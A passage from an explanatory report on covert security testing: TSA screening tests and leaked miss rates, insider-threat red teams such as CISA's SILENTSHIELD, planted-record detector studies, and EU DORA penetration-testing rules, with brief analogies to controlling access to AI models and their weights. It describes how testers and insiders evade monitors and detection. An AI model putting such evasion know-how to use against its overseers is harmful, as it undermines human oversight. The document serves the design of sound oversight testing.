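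| Security Operations, travelling teams | About 30 TSA staff drawn from airports, in six teams | Whether screeners follow procedures | None to the airport they visit |
| Security Operations, airport teams | Local recruits who do not work at the airport under test | Whether screeners follow procedures | Local TSA staff run the tests, and local managers answer for the screeners |

In July 2018 TSA began moving Security Operations' covert tests to Inspection, which had redesigned its own tests two years earlier. Before the redesign, some of Inspection's testers kept returning to the same airports, where screeners might recognize them. Inspection now picks airports at random from the size groups it wants to study, and tells an airport's director only just before a test starts. Testers go to several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because they can't reliably stop word from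 spreading once one checkpoint knows about the test.

For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, Inspection ran 280 tests at larger airports to see whether certain assembled bombs in carry-on bags would get through. Inspection decides in advance which results to leave out, such as those from a screener who has already faced the same item, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones later. GAO judged the two reports from this process to be sound. But by June 2019, TSA had closed none of the nine vulnerabilities that Inspection had submitted for repair, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) testimony.

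### Tests that the airport's own staff run

In 2015 a contractor repeated covert tests that TSA's airport staff had been running and found that screeners did worse than in the staff's tests. TSA concluded that its earlier figures had probably overstated screeners' performance, in part because local staff had trouble keeping the tests covert. It then set up the travelling teams to repeat a sample of the local tests. If both groups follow the same instructions and use the same scenarios, they should find similar national detection rates, so TSA treats a large gap as a sign that something is wrong with the local tests.

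GAO made the comparison using 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. For checked baggage, the two detection rates were close enough to meet TSA's standard. For both kinds of checkpoint test, the travelling teams recorded lower detection rates in all three half-year periods, and the gap was always wider than TSA allowed, though it was generally narrowing by 2018. TSA keeps the rates and the permitted gap secret.

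GAO's investigators saw some likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests stood at the checkpoint during the tests, which staff there said was routine. Any screener who knew the official could guess what was happening. At another airport, a screener said colleagues often recognized a test because the testers hid the items in the same bag every time. Screeners caught the item in every local test that GAO watched, but missed it in many of the travelling teams' tests. GAO saw only 22 of Security Operations' tests, too few to establish much alone, but they fit the national pattern.

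Checked baggage may have escaped the problem because the people who screen it normally see the bag but not the tester or the official. The gap may also exist because some tests were easier than others, since about 80 local teams built their own devices from a standard kit plus whatever they bought themselves.

TSA reported the faulty local checkpoint and baggage rates every quarter to the White House's Office of Management and Budget as a measure of screeners' performance. From fiscal year 2018 it also judged airport directors partly on how close their local rates came to those of the travelling teams. This was a sensible incentive because it rewarded directors for accurate tests rather than high scores.

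TSA later went further than GAO. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, TSA reviewed the programme and concluded that neither the local results nor the travelling teams' results were reliable enough for national analysis. In December 2018 it stopped using the travelling teams as a check. In March 2020 it introduced "Index Testing", which uses detailed instructions and a selection of airports to track detection rates for certain items over time.

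A coordinator at the checkpoint gives a test away by accident. People have also given tests away on purpose, as in a 2006 email discussed in the section on secrecy. *Homeland Security to investigate whether airport screeners are tipped off* (domain-b, 2007) reports an inquiry into suspected tip-offs at six airports.

### Secret results and leaked numbers

Official reports on the checkpoint tests give no detection rates. The public summary of the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) is a single paragraph that lists vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and mentions eight recommendations without describing them. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) testified that his office had run eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004, but he could describe the 2015 results only as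 "troubling and disappointing".

The well-known failure rates come from press reports. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got weapons or simulated explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 95 percent. For the 2017 tests, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) relied on an unnamed source who had seen or heard about the classified report. The source said the failure rate was more than half and, when asked about 80 percent, replied, "You are in the ballpark." That answer is much less precise than the "80 percent failure rate" that people often quote.

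Older leaks show lower miss rates. In tests at 32 American airports, screeners missed 70 percent of knives, 60 percent of simulated explosives and 30 percent of guns, according to a source cited in AccessWDUN's *Guns and knives got through airport checkpoints after Sept. 11, inspector says* (2002). The German magazine *Der Spiegel* obtained results for 367 tests at Frankfurt in the first half of 2006. Testers got through about a third of the time, according to AviationPros' *German Airport Security Faulty?* (2006).

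These figures cannot show whether screening got better or worse, because each set of tests used its own items and methods. The 2015 tests, for example, targeted only the software that spots objects under clothing on a body scan and the screeners who respond to it, so their 95 percent miss rate is not the chance that an ordinary gun in an ordinary bag would get through.

Even so, screeners probably did badly, as the leaks reported. TSA responded to the 2015 tests with a list of 22 major corrective actions, and after a classified briefing on the 2017 tests Representative Mike Rogers told its head, "This agency that you run is broken badly." Bumgardner also said that the inspector general's results since 2014 were consistent with TSA's own internal tests, though he did not say which of TSA's programmes he meant.

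### Guards at federal buildings

GAO has published detection rates for a similar job, the screening of visitors to federal buildings. The Federal Protective Service, another part of Homeland Security, oversees about 13,000 guards who work for private contractors. In early 2024 GAO investigators tried to carry a bag containing a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 buildings, 11 of them in the higher-risk categories. The guards found the item in 14 of 27 attempts. GAO (2024) gave Congress the preliminary result that July, and GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) contains the final account of the same tests.

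GAO did not choose the buildings at random, so its result is not a national rate. But the Service's internal testers got results similar to GAO's, unlike at the airport checkpoints, where internal and external results differed. Guards missed the item in about half of the Service's 488 covert tests between fiscal years 2020 and 2023. They did worse in internal tests reported in 2010, identifying the item in 18 of 53, but the tests may have differed too much for a fair comparison.

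The Service's records had other flaws. GAO started with 529 of them and discarded 41 because the written account did not describe a covert test with a prohibited item, did not support the recorded outcome or contained too little information. Staff had entered similar outcomes as a pass in some records and a fail in others. In more than 80 percent of the remaining records, they gave "human factor" as the reason for failure, whereas TSA's testers had to choose among three human factors. The Service's staff used the label even in some cases where the narrative pointed to faulty equipment or to a guard who had not done the second search properly.

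Over the same four years, guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items on real visitors, but nobody knows how many they missed. Covert testers know how many items they brought, so they can calculate the share that guards find. Doubling the 750,000 based on the test results would not give a reliable total, since many real visitors have merely forgotten a pocketknife and make no effort to hide it.

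### Why people miss what they rarely see

Screening is difficult partly because real threats are rare. TSA screens about two million passengers a day, so even 12,000 covert tests a year are only about one for every 60,000 passengers. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the classic experiment, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

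Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates two possible reasons for missing a threat. One is low sensitivity, meaning the person has trouble telling targets from everything else, and the other is a high criterion, meaning the person wants a lot of evidence before answering "yes". If H is the share of targets found and F the share of harmless images wrongly flagged, then sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A screener with a sensitivity of 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 would miss 11 percent of threats and wrongly stop 11 percent of harmless bags. If the same screener began to want more evidence, so that the criterion rose to 0.75 while sensitivity stayed the same, they would miss 31 percent of threats and wrongly stop only 2 percent of harmless bags.

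People do seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", with their criterion shifting by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell when a target was present, did not change reliably. There was no reliable difference between novices and professionals. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean the average is too high. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, as in many laboratory experiments. Screeners get little such feedback on real bags, so laboratory results may overstate the effect at airports.

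If the criterion is the problem, more training in what a bomb looks like may do little for a screener who has stopped expecting one. Several covert tests in quick succession would make threats seem common, and screeners might then do better than on a normal day, which is another reason for Inspection's testers to leave after one round.

Airports try to keep X-ray operators expecting threats by using threat image projection, software that inserts false threats into the images they see. At checkpoints it usually adds a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. On some checked-baggage machines it shows an entire bag that does not exist. Operators who spot a false threat get an immediate message that it was a projection. Many countries require the system, and supervisors use operators' scores to identify those who need more training. By 2000 the FAA was also planning to use the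 scores to certify screening companies.

Threat image projection tests X-ray operators throughout the day. They know that false threats will appear but not when, and each builds up an individual record that a few covert tests a year could not supply. But the software tests only how well operators read the image, not whether their colleagues would find the object when they opened the bag or whether the scanner would have picked up a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, also point out that some projections look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenes, which could make the system less effective.

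False threats might improve screeners' detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among L-shapes, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. They added 50 extra displays, with a T in half of them for one group and in all of them for the other, and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T. With these additions, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2 percent. In a second experiment the students searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays.

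Eye tracking suggested that the extra displays drew the students' eyes towards shapes like those they had been shown, without changing their criterion. If the same holds for X-ray operators, projecting mostly guns would do little to help them find an unfamiliar bomb. However, letters on a plain background are very different from a packed suitcase, and the students were not professional screeners.

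### Through the doors and onto the aircraft

Some airport testers carry no hidden object and only try to enter areas without permission, which means getting past a door, a gate or an employee who should ask for a badge. These tests are the closest airport equivalent to testing who can get access to an AI model.

The best public figures are from before 2001. Between December 1998 and April 1999, testers from the Transportation Department's inspector general tried 173 times to enter secure areas at eight major airports and succeeded 117 times. They then boarded aircraft of 35 airlines, by coincidence also 117 times. Passengers were already on board 18 of the planes, and in 12 cases the testers were seated and ready for departure when they ended the test. Most of the entries that led to an aircraft would have failed if employees had made sure doors closed behind them, challenged people who followed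 them in, or controlled vehicle gates and cargo buildings.

The FAA then ran its own tests.

| Period | Tester | Airports | Attempts that got into a secure area |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 to April 1999 | Inspector general | 8 | 68% |
| Spring 1999 | FAA | 79 | 56% |
| December 1999 to January 2000 | FAA | 10 | 40%, without a challenge |
| February to March 2000 | FAA | 83 | 31%, without a challenge |

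The FAA called its spring 1999 results "strikingly" different from the inspector general's and reported a dramatic improvement. But it measured whether testers could stay on an aircraft for three minutes or more without being challenged, and in 96 percent of its roughly 3,000 tests, nobody did. The inspector general's testers had not had to stay on board for any set time, and some of the FAA's tests, such as driving through a vehicle gate, could not have ended on an aircraft. When the inspector general's office compared how often testers got in, the gap was smaller, with 56 percent succeeding in the FAA's tests and 68 percent in its own.

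The later fall to 31 percent is more convincing, and the auditors credited it to widespread testing combined with fixing the faults. At one airport that kept failing, the FAA demanded action, the airport put guards on the doors, and the entries stopped being a problem. Some caution is warranted, though, because the FAA tested a different set of airports each time, the last two rates count only entries that no employee challenged, and staff had probably heard about the campaign by then. FAA agents still boarded 82 aircraft in the last round.

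Around the same time, GAO agents tried a different method, using fake law-enforcement badges obtained from public sources. GAO's *Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports* describes how they got into all 19 federal sites and both commercial airports they tried, 18 of the 21 at the first attempt. The inspector general's testers had mostly exploited employees who did not look at who was behind them, whereas the people GAO's agents dealt with did look but accepted every badge without checking that it was real.

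Since Homeland Security took over, the results have been secret, so nobody outside government can tell whether a stranger would get in more or less often today than in 2000. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Secured Airport Areas* (2012) omits even the number of tests and the names of the airports. TSA fully accepted only three of its six recommendations. The same office's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019) covered tests of the various kinds of access control and the employee screening programmes at nine airports. Bumgardner told Congress that the office had found both human and procedural weaknesses, and TSA accepted all six recommendations.

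In the late 1990s, people could also get into secured areas without deceiving anyone, because some airport badges still worked after their holders no longer needed access. The Transportation Department's auditors checked 2,586 badges at six airports and found 234 of this kind. One regional airline could not account for 22 of its 119 active badges, including five that belonged to employees it had dismissed before 1998.

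## Tests in which someone plays a dishonest insider

Locks, badge readers and passwords keep out people without permission, but they do not stop a current employee who decides to steal or a former airline employee whose badge still opens the door. A test that uses a dishonest insider therefore has to examine the controls that still apply inside. A sensitive action may require a second person's approval. A rule may limit the purpose of someone's access, so that a payroll clerk can open salary records to pay staff but not to look up a neighbour. Logs record who did what, but somebody has to read them, recognize the odd entry and step in. Similar controls, covered in a later section, apply to an engineer at an AI company who may run a model but not copy its weights.

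In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan (2014) found that an insider had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They collected cases from spying, banking, casinos and the military so that nuclear managers could learn from other people's mistakes.

Two tests at the US Interior Department had very different results depending on where the testers started. In the earlier one, testers from the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) attacked its public-facing systems under agreed rules and, according to the OIG, checked its incident-tracking system to see whether staff had caught them. The OIG's *DOI's Cyber Threat Detection and Defense Controls* (2022) reports that the office closed the evaluation because the department had detected the attacks and responded to them.

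In the later test, the office tried to take data out. Interior Department OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) describes a week in which testers made more than 100 attempts to remove invented personal data from a system hosted by a commercial cloud company. The real system holds sensitive information on tens of thousands of federal employees. The testers watched the department's logs as they worked. The department's data loss prevention software blocked none of the attempts, no analyst recognized any as malicious, and the testers took out more than a gigabyte. SC Media's *Department of Interior OIG successfully hacks agency cloud in test* adds that they worked from a virtual machine already inside the department's cloud.

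The testers were imitating a sophisticated outside attacker who had got in, but an employee with the same access would have faced the same controls. The two tests used different systems and tools, so the comparison is imperfect, but anyone who had relied on the 2022 result to judge whether the department could stop data from leaving would have been badly wrong.

### Choosing a role and keeping the time

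The overseer first chooses a role, such as a clerk, a system administrator or a contractor, and gives the tester the access that goes with it. The tester also needs to know what a person in that job would know. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, where staff passed through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, in the hallway to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays the building next door released so much radiation while making medical isotopes that it set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Everyone who worked there would have known to plan a theft for a Thursday, but a tester who didn't know about the schedule could have come on another day and found both detectors working.

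The tester next needs a goal that someone can check and that does no harm if achieved, such as copying a file of invented personal data. Telling the tester to see how far they can get may uncover more weaknesses, but it makes it hard to say afterwards how often a particular control held. The tester then pursues the goal using means the role would allow, and records the time of every step.

For each attempt, the overseer records whether a control blocked it, whether anyone noticed it, whether anyone acted on it, and when each of these happened. Suppose the tester first breaks a rule at time t₀, someone recognizes the act as suspicious at t₁, and someone cuts off the access at t₂. The time to detect is t₁ − t₀ and the time to respond is t₂ − t₁. If nobody has noticed anything when the test ends at time T, the time to detect is known only to be longer than T − t₀. The overseer has to compare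 the total, t₂ − t₀, with the time the insider needs. Two days is quick enough to stop an embezzler who takes a little every month, but too slow to stop someone who can copy a file in ten minutes.

Overseers need to score detection and response separately because an alarm can go off without anyone acting on it. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters went through four layers of fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee and set off several intrusion detectors. A test of the sensors alone would have counted this as a success, but no guard checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall of a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. The protesters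 were outsiders, but a dishonest employee would have benefited from the same slow response.

### Five months inside a federal agency

In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the civilian government's networks, ran an unannounced test on a large federal agency that it has not named. CISA calls this kind of test a SILENTSHIELD assessment. According to the account it published in July 2024, the testers spent about five months imitating hackers working for a foreign state, then about three months working openly with the agency's security staff to improve its defences.

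The testers broke in from outside but then did much of their work through the accounts of real staff, so the agency had to tell a legitimate user from someone misusing that user's access. They gained control of the agency's main Windows network and reached its most sensitive servers, none of which had any noticeable extra protection. They also crossed into another government organization that had a trusted connection to the first.

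After five months, the testers told the agency's security operations centre, which watches the network for attacks, what they had been doing. Until then, the centre had not asked whether any suspicious activity was part of a test, and it did not seem to be investigating any. CISA reported that defenders never detected the team in this phase.

The agency did detect some signs of the intrusion. Security software on its computers caught and isolated several of the testers' tools, including the one in the email that got them into the Windows network, but checking those alerts was not always part of the staff's daily routine. System administrators in another part of the agency spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network. The testers saw this and avoided them, and the security centre never heard about the inquiry. A fault in one of the testers' tools also sent eight gigabytes of data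 across the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual.

So the agency's problem was more that nobody connected the alerts than that it lacked detection. An insider test that recorded only whether the security centre raised the alarm would have missed this, and the agency might have bought more detection software when it needed someone to read the alerts it already had. The agency was also slow to act on a direct warning. Early in the test, the team told the agency's trusted agents about the unpatched server it had used, but the agency took more than two weeks to install an existing patch.

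Insider tests could copy one feature of CISA's design. After the testers reached their objectives, they began imitating less skilled attackers, using a wider mix of tools, to attract the defenders' attention. A test that gradually becomes more obvious can show how blatant an insider would have to be before someone steps in, which is more informative than a single failure at one level of skill. The testers also left the system logs in place so the agency could reconstruct what had happened.

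The agency's defenders were used to catching its internal red teams, which relied on particular methods. When CISA used different methods, it got past nearly all the detection rules. Airport screeners had similarly learned to recognize a test by the bag.

This result comes from one agency and cannot be generalized to the rest of the government. CISA also tests organizations that request it, such as the infrastructure operator in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, but those organizations at least know that a test is coming.

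### Inventing insiders in real records

Playing a dishonest insider on a live network is slow and produces only one scenario at a time. A faster method is to take real records of employees' computer activity, add the traces a dishonest employee would have left, and test whether software can find them.

The best-known experiment of this kind began with a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reported the early results. An unnamed organization supplied monitoring data on about 5,500 people, with names disguised. Software on their computers logged about 1,000 actions per person per day, or 5.5 million records a day in total, covering file access, email, instant messages, printing and web use.

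An independent red team led by CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote scenarios based on real insider cases. It then picked employees whose normal work fitted each scenario and added the invented actions to their records. The researchers looking for these employees did not know whose records had been altered, how many there were or what the employees were supposed to have done until they had handed in their results. The red team altered the records of 13 users in September 2012 and six in October. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired over email and instant messages to steal their employer's intellectual property and start a rival company. In another, users tried to get around the monitoring software.

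Dishonest insiders are hard to find because they know the systems, have permission to use them and spend most of their time doing their jobs. Actions such as copying a file or sending an email are each normal on their own, and only the combination reveals the insider. The evidence needed to confirm the suspicion, such as whether someone has been moved off a project, may be in personnel files that the monitoring software can't access.

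One of the more successful detectors trained a classifier to tell real records from artificial ones, then flagged the real records that looked artificial. It made the artificial records by drawing each feature, such as the number of files copied, independently of the others, which removed the usual relationships between features. It did best when it compared each of a person's days with that person's other days. Another detector looked for the leader of a small conspiracy by examining each person's file activity together with that of the people they exchanged messages with.

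The researchers scored detectors mainly by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen altered day as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scrambling detector reached 0.979 in October, the best single result in the paper's summary.

| Detector and month | AUC | Altered days in the 50 most suspicious | Altered days in the 5,000 most suspicious |
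|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling, September | 0.970 | 2 of 98 | 72 of 98 |
| Conspiracy leader, September | 0.806 | 9 of 98 | 48 of 98 |
| Scrambling, October | 0.979 | 2 of 44 | 37 of 44 |
| Conspiracy leader, October | 0.789 | 6 of 44 | 15 of 44 |

An AUC of 0.979 is not much help to an analyst who has only an afternoon to check results. The October data covered about 150,000 person-days, and on average an altered day would still rank below about 2.1 percent of the ordinary ones, or roughly 3,000 innocent days. The conspiracy detector had a much worse AUC in both months but put at least three times as many altered days in the top 50. It had been built to find people who behave like the leader of a small group of thieves, and it found fewer of the other altered days.

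An analyst does not need every altered day, though, because one good lead can be enough to find the other conspirators. In October, the most suspicious altered days from the two conspiracies ranked 13th and 17th, which is impressive given that the alterations made up about half a percent of each conspirator's activity.

The 0.979 also came from a set of 484 experiments that the team ran on the two months of data. It could see which had worked only after it received the answers. A company hunting for a real insider would have no answers and no way to know which detector to trust. In 2017 Goldberg, Young and colleagues addressed this in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* by combining the detectors automatically, without using the answers. Their method rewards agreement among detectors and gives priority to adding ones whose errors differ.

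The follow-up covered 16 months and 54 planted instances of 28 scenarios. The best single detector changed from month to month, and the combination came within about five percent of it on average. Across the instances where the researchers could compare the combination with a detector designed for that kind of crime, it had an average AUC of 0.87 and usually outperformed the specialized detector. This is the more believable estimate of what such software could do at the time against an insider whose plan nobody had foreseen. By the same arithmetic, a typical altered day would rank below nearly 20,000 innocent ones.

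Both studies are old by software standards, and newer detectors may do much better. Some later work uses a public CERT database that blends details of real insider cases into simulated records. Simulating employees avoids privacy problems, but the ordinary behaviour is then invented too, so a detector may be picking up patterns in the simulator.

Planting records also leaves some things unmeasured, whichever detection software is used. The researchers treated all the genuine activity as innocent, so they could not tell a false alarm from the discovery of a real thief. The results also depended on what the red team had thought of. Detectors for web use did poorly in 2013 partly because the planted insiders seldom used the web. The invented records went into a separate research copy of the data, so no control could block anything, and the organization's security staff did not have to notice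 anything or decide what to do. Of the three things to record in an insider test, this method measures only whether software noticed the insider.

### Asking someone to break a rule

Some controls against insiders depend almost entirely on other people. For example, the strength of a rule that payments need two signatures depends on whether the second person checks what they are signing. To test that, someone who works at the organization has to ask for a signature that should be refused.

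A security office might recruit an employee or place a temporary worker in a unit, tell almost nobody there, and have that person try something forbidden but harmless. The tester could ask a colleague to approve a transfer without the paperwork, or carry a dummy item past the guards. A colleague who refuses has blocked the attempt, but if the colleague tells no one, a real thief could ask somebody else the next day. The overseer should therefore record the refusal and the report separately, along with how long the report took to reach someone who could act.

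Controls on what leaves a building suit this kind of test. Bunn and Sagan describe a security expert from the Livermore weapons laboratory who met the makers of a radiation detector for building exits. Confident in the machine, they gave him a radioactive sample that it should have detected. He carried it through undetected three times out of five. The experiment was small and done by an expert, so it is better evidence of what a knowledgeable insider could do than of what an average one could.

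A larger study examined seals, which are supposed to show whether someone with access to a container has opened it. The researchers tried 120 common types and defeated every one without leaving signs that the usual inspections would catch. They took about five minutes on average and used materials from a hardware store. Some sophisticated seals did worse than simple ones when people used them as they do in the field, a weakness that would not show up in a specification.

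Private companies that expect theft do less of this testing than one might think. For *Preventing Insider Theft*, Bunn and Glynn (2013) interviewed security managers at several American casinos and at companies that make or distribute a narcotic with a high street value. Casino managers assumed that ordinary staff might steal, but they relied more on experience than on formal tests. One cashier control allowed small shortages, so a careful thief could stay just under the limit. Security training mostly covered procedures and did not regularly include mock thefts. The managers credited cameras and anonymous tip lines with catching people.

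The drug companies ran what they called red-team exercises, in which participants thought up ways to steal the drug and the security staff simulated their response. These exercises were useful for finding holes in the security plan, but nobody tried to carry pills out of the factory, so they didn't test whether the staff at the door followed the plan. Quality inspectors also continually sampled pills at random, and a batch with too little of the active ingredient could reveal that someone had been taking it.

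Bunn and Glynn spoke to a limited number of companies, all anonymous, and practice may have changed since 2013. The difference in attitude still makes sense, because a casino catches enough real thieves to learn from them and can tolerate losing some chips in the meantime. A site with material for a nuclear bomb cannot wait for a real theft to find out whether its controls work. Banks are somewhere in between, and some supervisors have banks' live systems tested in secret (see the section on secrecy).

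Some insiders have carried out their own tests without permission. During the wartime atomic bomb project, the physicist Richard Feynman opened colleagues' safes to show how weak the security was, and the laboratory barred him from certain facilities. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to draw attention to poor security and be rewarded for it. Both men may have found real weaknesses, but a colleague who caught either of them could not have known whether he meant harm, and nobody had arranged to stop the test if it went wrong.

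Even when a test is authorized, a tester who lies to colleagues may damage the trust that makes them report problems, and a guard who mistakes the test for a real theft may use force. Bunn and Sagan concede that realistic insider tests are very difficult, partly because they can endanger the testers or the plant.

### Grudges, conspiracies and bosses

Real insiders often differ from the people who play them, sometimes in ways that make a test too hard. A study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, which Bunn and Sagan cite, found that 92 percent of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. In 97 percent, supervisors or coworkers had already noticed worrying behaviour. A tester with a clean record and a pleasant manner shows none of these signs, so they could get away with something that a resentful employee would not.

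That advantage may be small in practice, because people often ignore the signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 with unescorted access, though not to their vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and talked to fellow union members about holy war. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan urge managers to ask how they could test whether staff report such things. One way would be to have a tester make a remark that colleagues are required to report, then see whether they do. This would need care, because if staff learned from the test to report every complaint, it could create the resentment it was meant to detect.

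The length of time an insider can take is harder to imitate. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. The red team in the planted-record experiments confined each scenario to one calendar month. According to Goldberg and colleagues, CERT had found that two thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month. The best detector could fail on the slower cases because it compared people with their own past, and somebody who copies slightly more files every week for a year gradually makes copying files look normal. SILENTSHIELD lasted much longer, but its testers were trying to take over a network quickly, not to change their behaviour without anyone noticing.

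Recruitment can also take time, or it can happen overnight. In 2004 thieves held the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland hostage to make the managers help steal £26 million. Opening the vault required two managers, and the thieves controlled both. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. An employer could not and should not stage a kidnapping as an exercise, but a test can assume that both insiders have already been recruited. Two testers can hold both halves of a two-person control and see whether a log, a camera or a third colleague catches the misuse that the control can no longer stop.

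Few organizations seem to plan for insiders working together. Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database of insider cases. But in a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, and none gave a group of insiders that rating. ATARC's *Insider Risk Best Practices* (2025), a working group's guide, treats collusion as a separate category. By this standard, the three conspirators in the 2012 records were more realistic than the usual lone tester. Bunn and Glynn explain that casinos and drug makers make collusion harder by choosing the two people from different departments, since they are less likely to know and trust each other. A test that used two friends from the same office would not test that safeguard.

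The largest gap in these tests may be the insider's rank. Testers usually play ordinary employees, but the people who run the security system have better opportunities. In one database, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI counterintelligence analyst convicted of spying in 2001, searched the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided transfers that would have required a lie-detector test. The SILENTSHIELD testers could similarly monitor the people looking for them, because the agency's staff discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the testers controlled.

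A security chief is unlikely to order a test in which the chief plays the thief, and anyone lower down would need the chief's approval, but an inspector general or a board could order one. Casinos partly guard against dishonest managers in daily operations by having the staff who watch the cameras report through a separate chain of command, so the general manager cannot tell them what to overlook.

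## Who is told in advance: secrecy, legal authority and safety

A board that secretly tests its own security chief still has to tell somebody. If guards catch the tester, someone must be able to tell them to lower their weapons, and someone with the authority to permit the break-in must have approved it beforehand. Each person who knows makes the test safer and easier to defend in court, but may also warn the staff being tested, either on purpose or by accident, such as by standing at the checkpoint at the wrong moment. If everyone who knew had an independent 2 percent chance of giving the test away, a group of five would leak about one test in ten, and a group of thirty would leak nearly half.

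### Permission, trusted agents and a way to stop

Testers first get written permission from someone with the authority to give it. The letter lists the places and systems to be tested, the dates and the methods allowed, and testers carry a copy with phone numbers that are answered at any hour. It can be hard to find the right person to sign. A tenant can permit a simulated break-in at its own office but perhaps not in the landlord's basement, and a company can't authorize an attack on its supplier's computers on its own.

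The organization then picks its trusted agents, who need enough seniority to stop the test. At least one should work where reports of suspicious activity arrive, so the agents hear quickly when staff notice something. Leaving out the people whose work is under test is awkward because they often know the systems best.

Testers and trusted agents also agree on a stop signal, a phrase or a call that ends the test at once. Testers also need a rule for when to stop pretending without waiting for the signal, such as when a guard draws a weapon.

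Someone has to be able to tell the test from a real incident. When staff raise an alarm, a trusted agent compares the time, place and method of the suspected attack with the testers' log. If they don't match, the attack may be real. But if the agent says "that isn't us" about real attacks and stays silent about the others, staff can infer which ones are tests. It is safer if the agent tells staff to treat every alarm as real and steps in only when their response is about to do harm.

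### The European Union's tests of financial firms

Most of this is now law for financial firms in the European Union. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. Its Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, hired attackers target the firm's live systems with methods that criminals or hostile states would probably use.

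The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which apply by default to the most important banks, large payment companies, and stock exchanges and insurers above certain sizes. The Commission wants the tests to be covert because security staff who knew of one would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The firm itself knows about the test, but the staff defending it are not told.

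| Who | What they do | When they learn of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Control team (the firm's trusted agents) | Manages the test, hires the testers and can suspend the attack | At the start |
| The firm's management body | Approves the scope of the test | At the start |
| Test managers at the financial authority | Approve the plans and check that the firm follows the rules | At the start |
| Threat intelligence provider | Works out who might attack the firm and how | When the firm involves it |
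| Testers | Carry out the attack | When the firm involves them |
| Blue team (the firm's defenders) | Detects and responds, as on any other day | After the attack ends |

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the tests of the euro area's largest banks. Under its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), each bank's regular supervisors also comment on the scope and later assess the results. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers off supervisory work on the same firm during the test, partly to keep the test secret.

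The firm has six months from the authority's letter to submit the scope. Gathering intelligence takes about four weeks, and the attack must last at least twelve weeks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) suggests 24 weeks for preparation, 4 to 6 for intelligence, 14 or 15 for the attack phase and 18 for closing the test, about 14 months in all. For roughly the first ten months, the control team has to hide the test from colleagues while appearing to do its normal work. This must be hard, since the team's leader may spend up to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase. The ECB wants the team to be as small as possible and recommends confidentiality agreements. Everyone involved uses a code name for the test.

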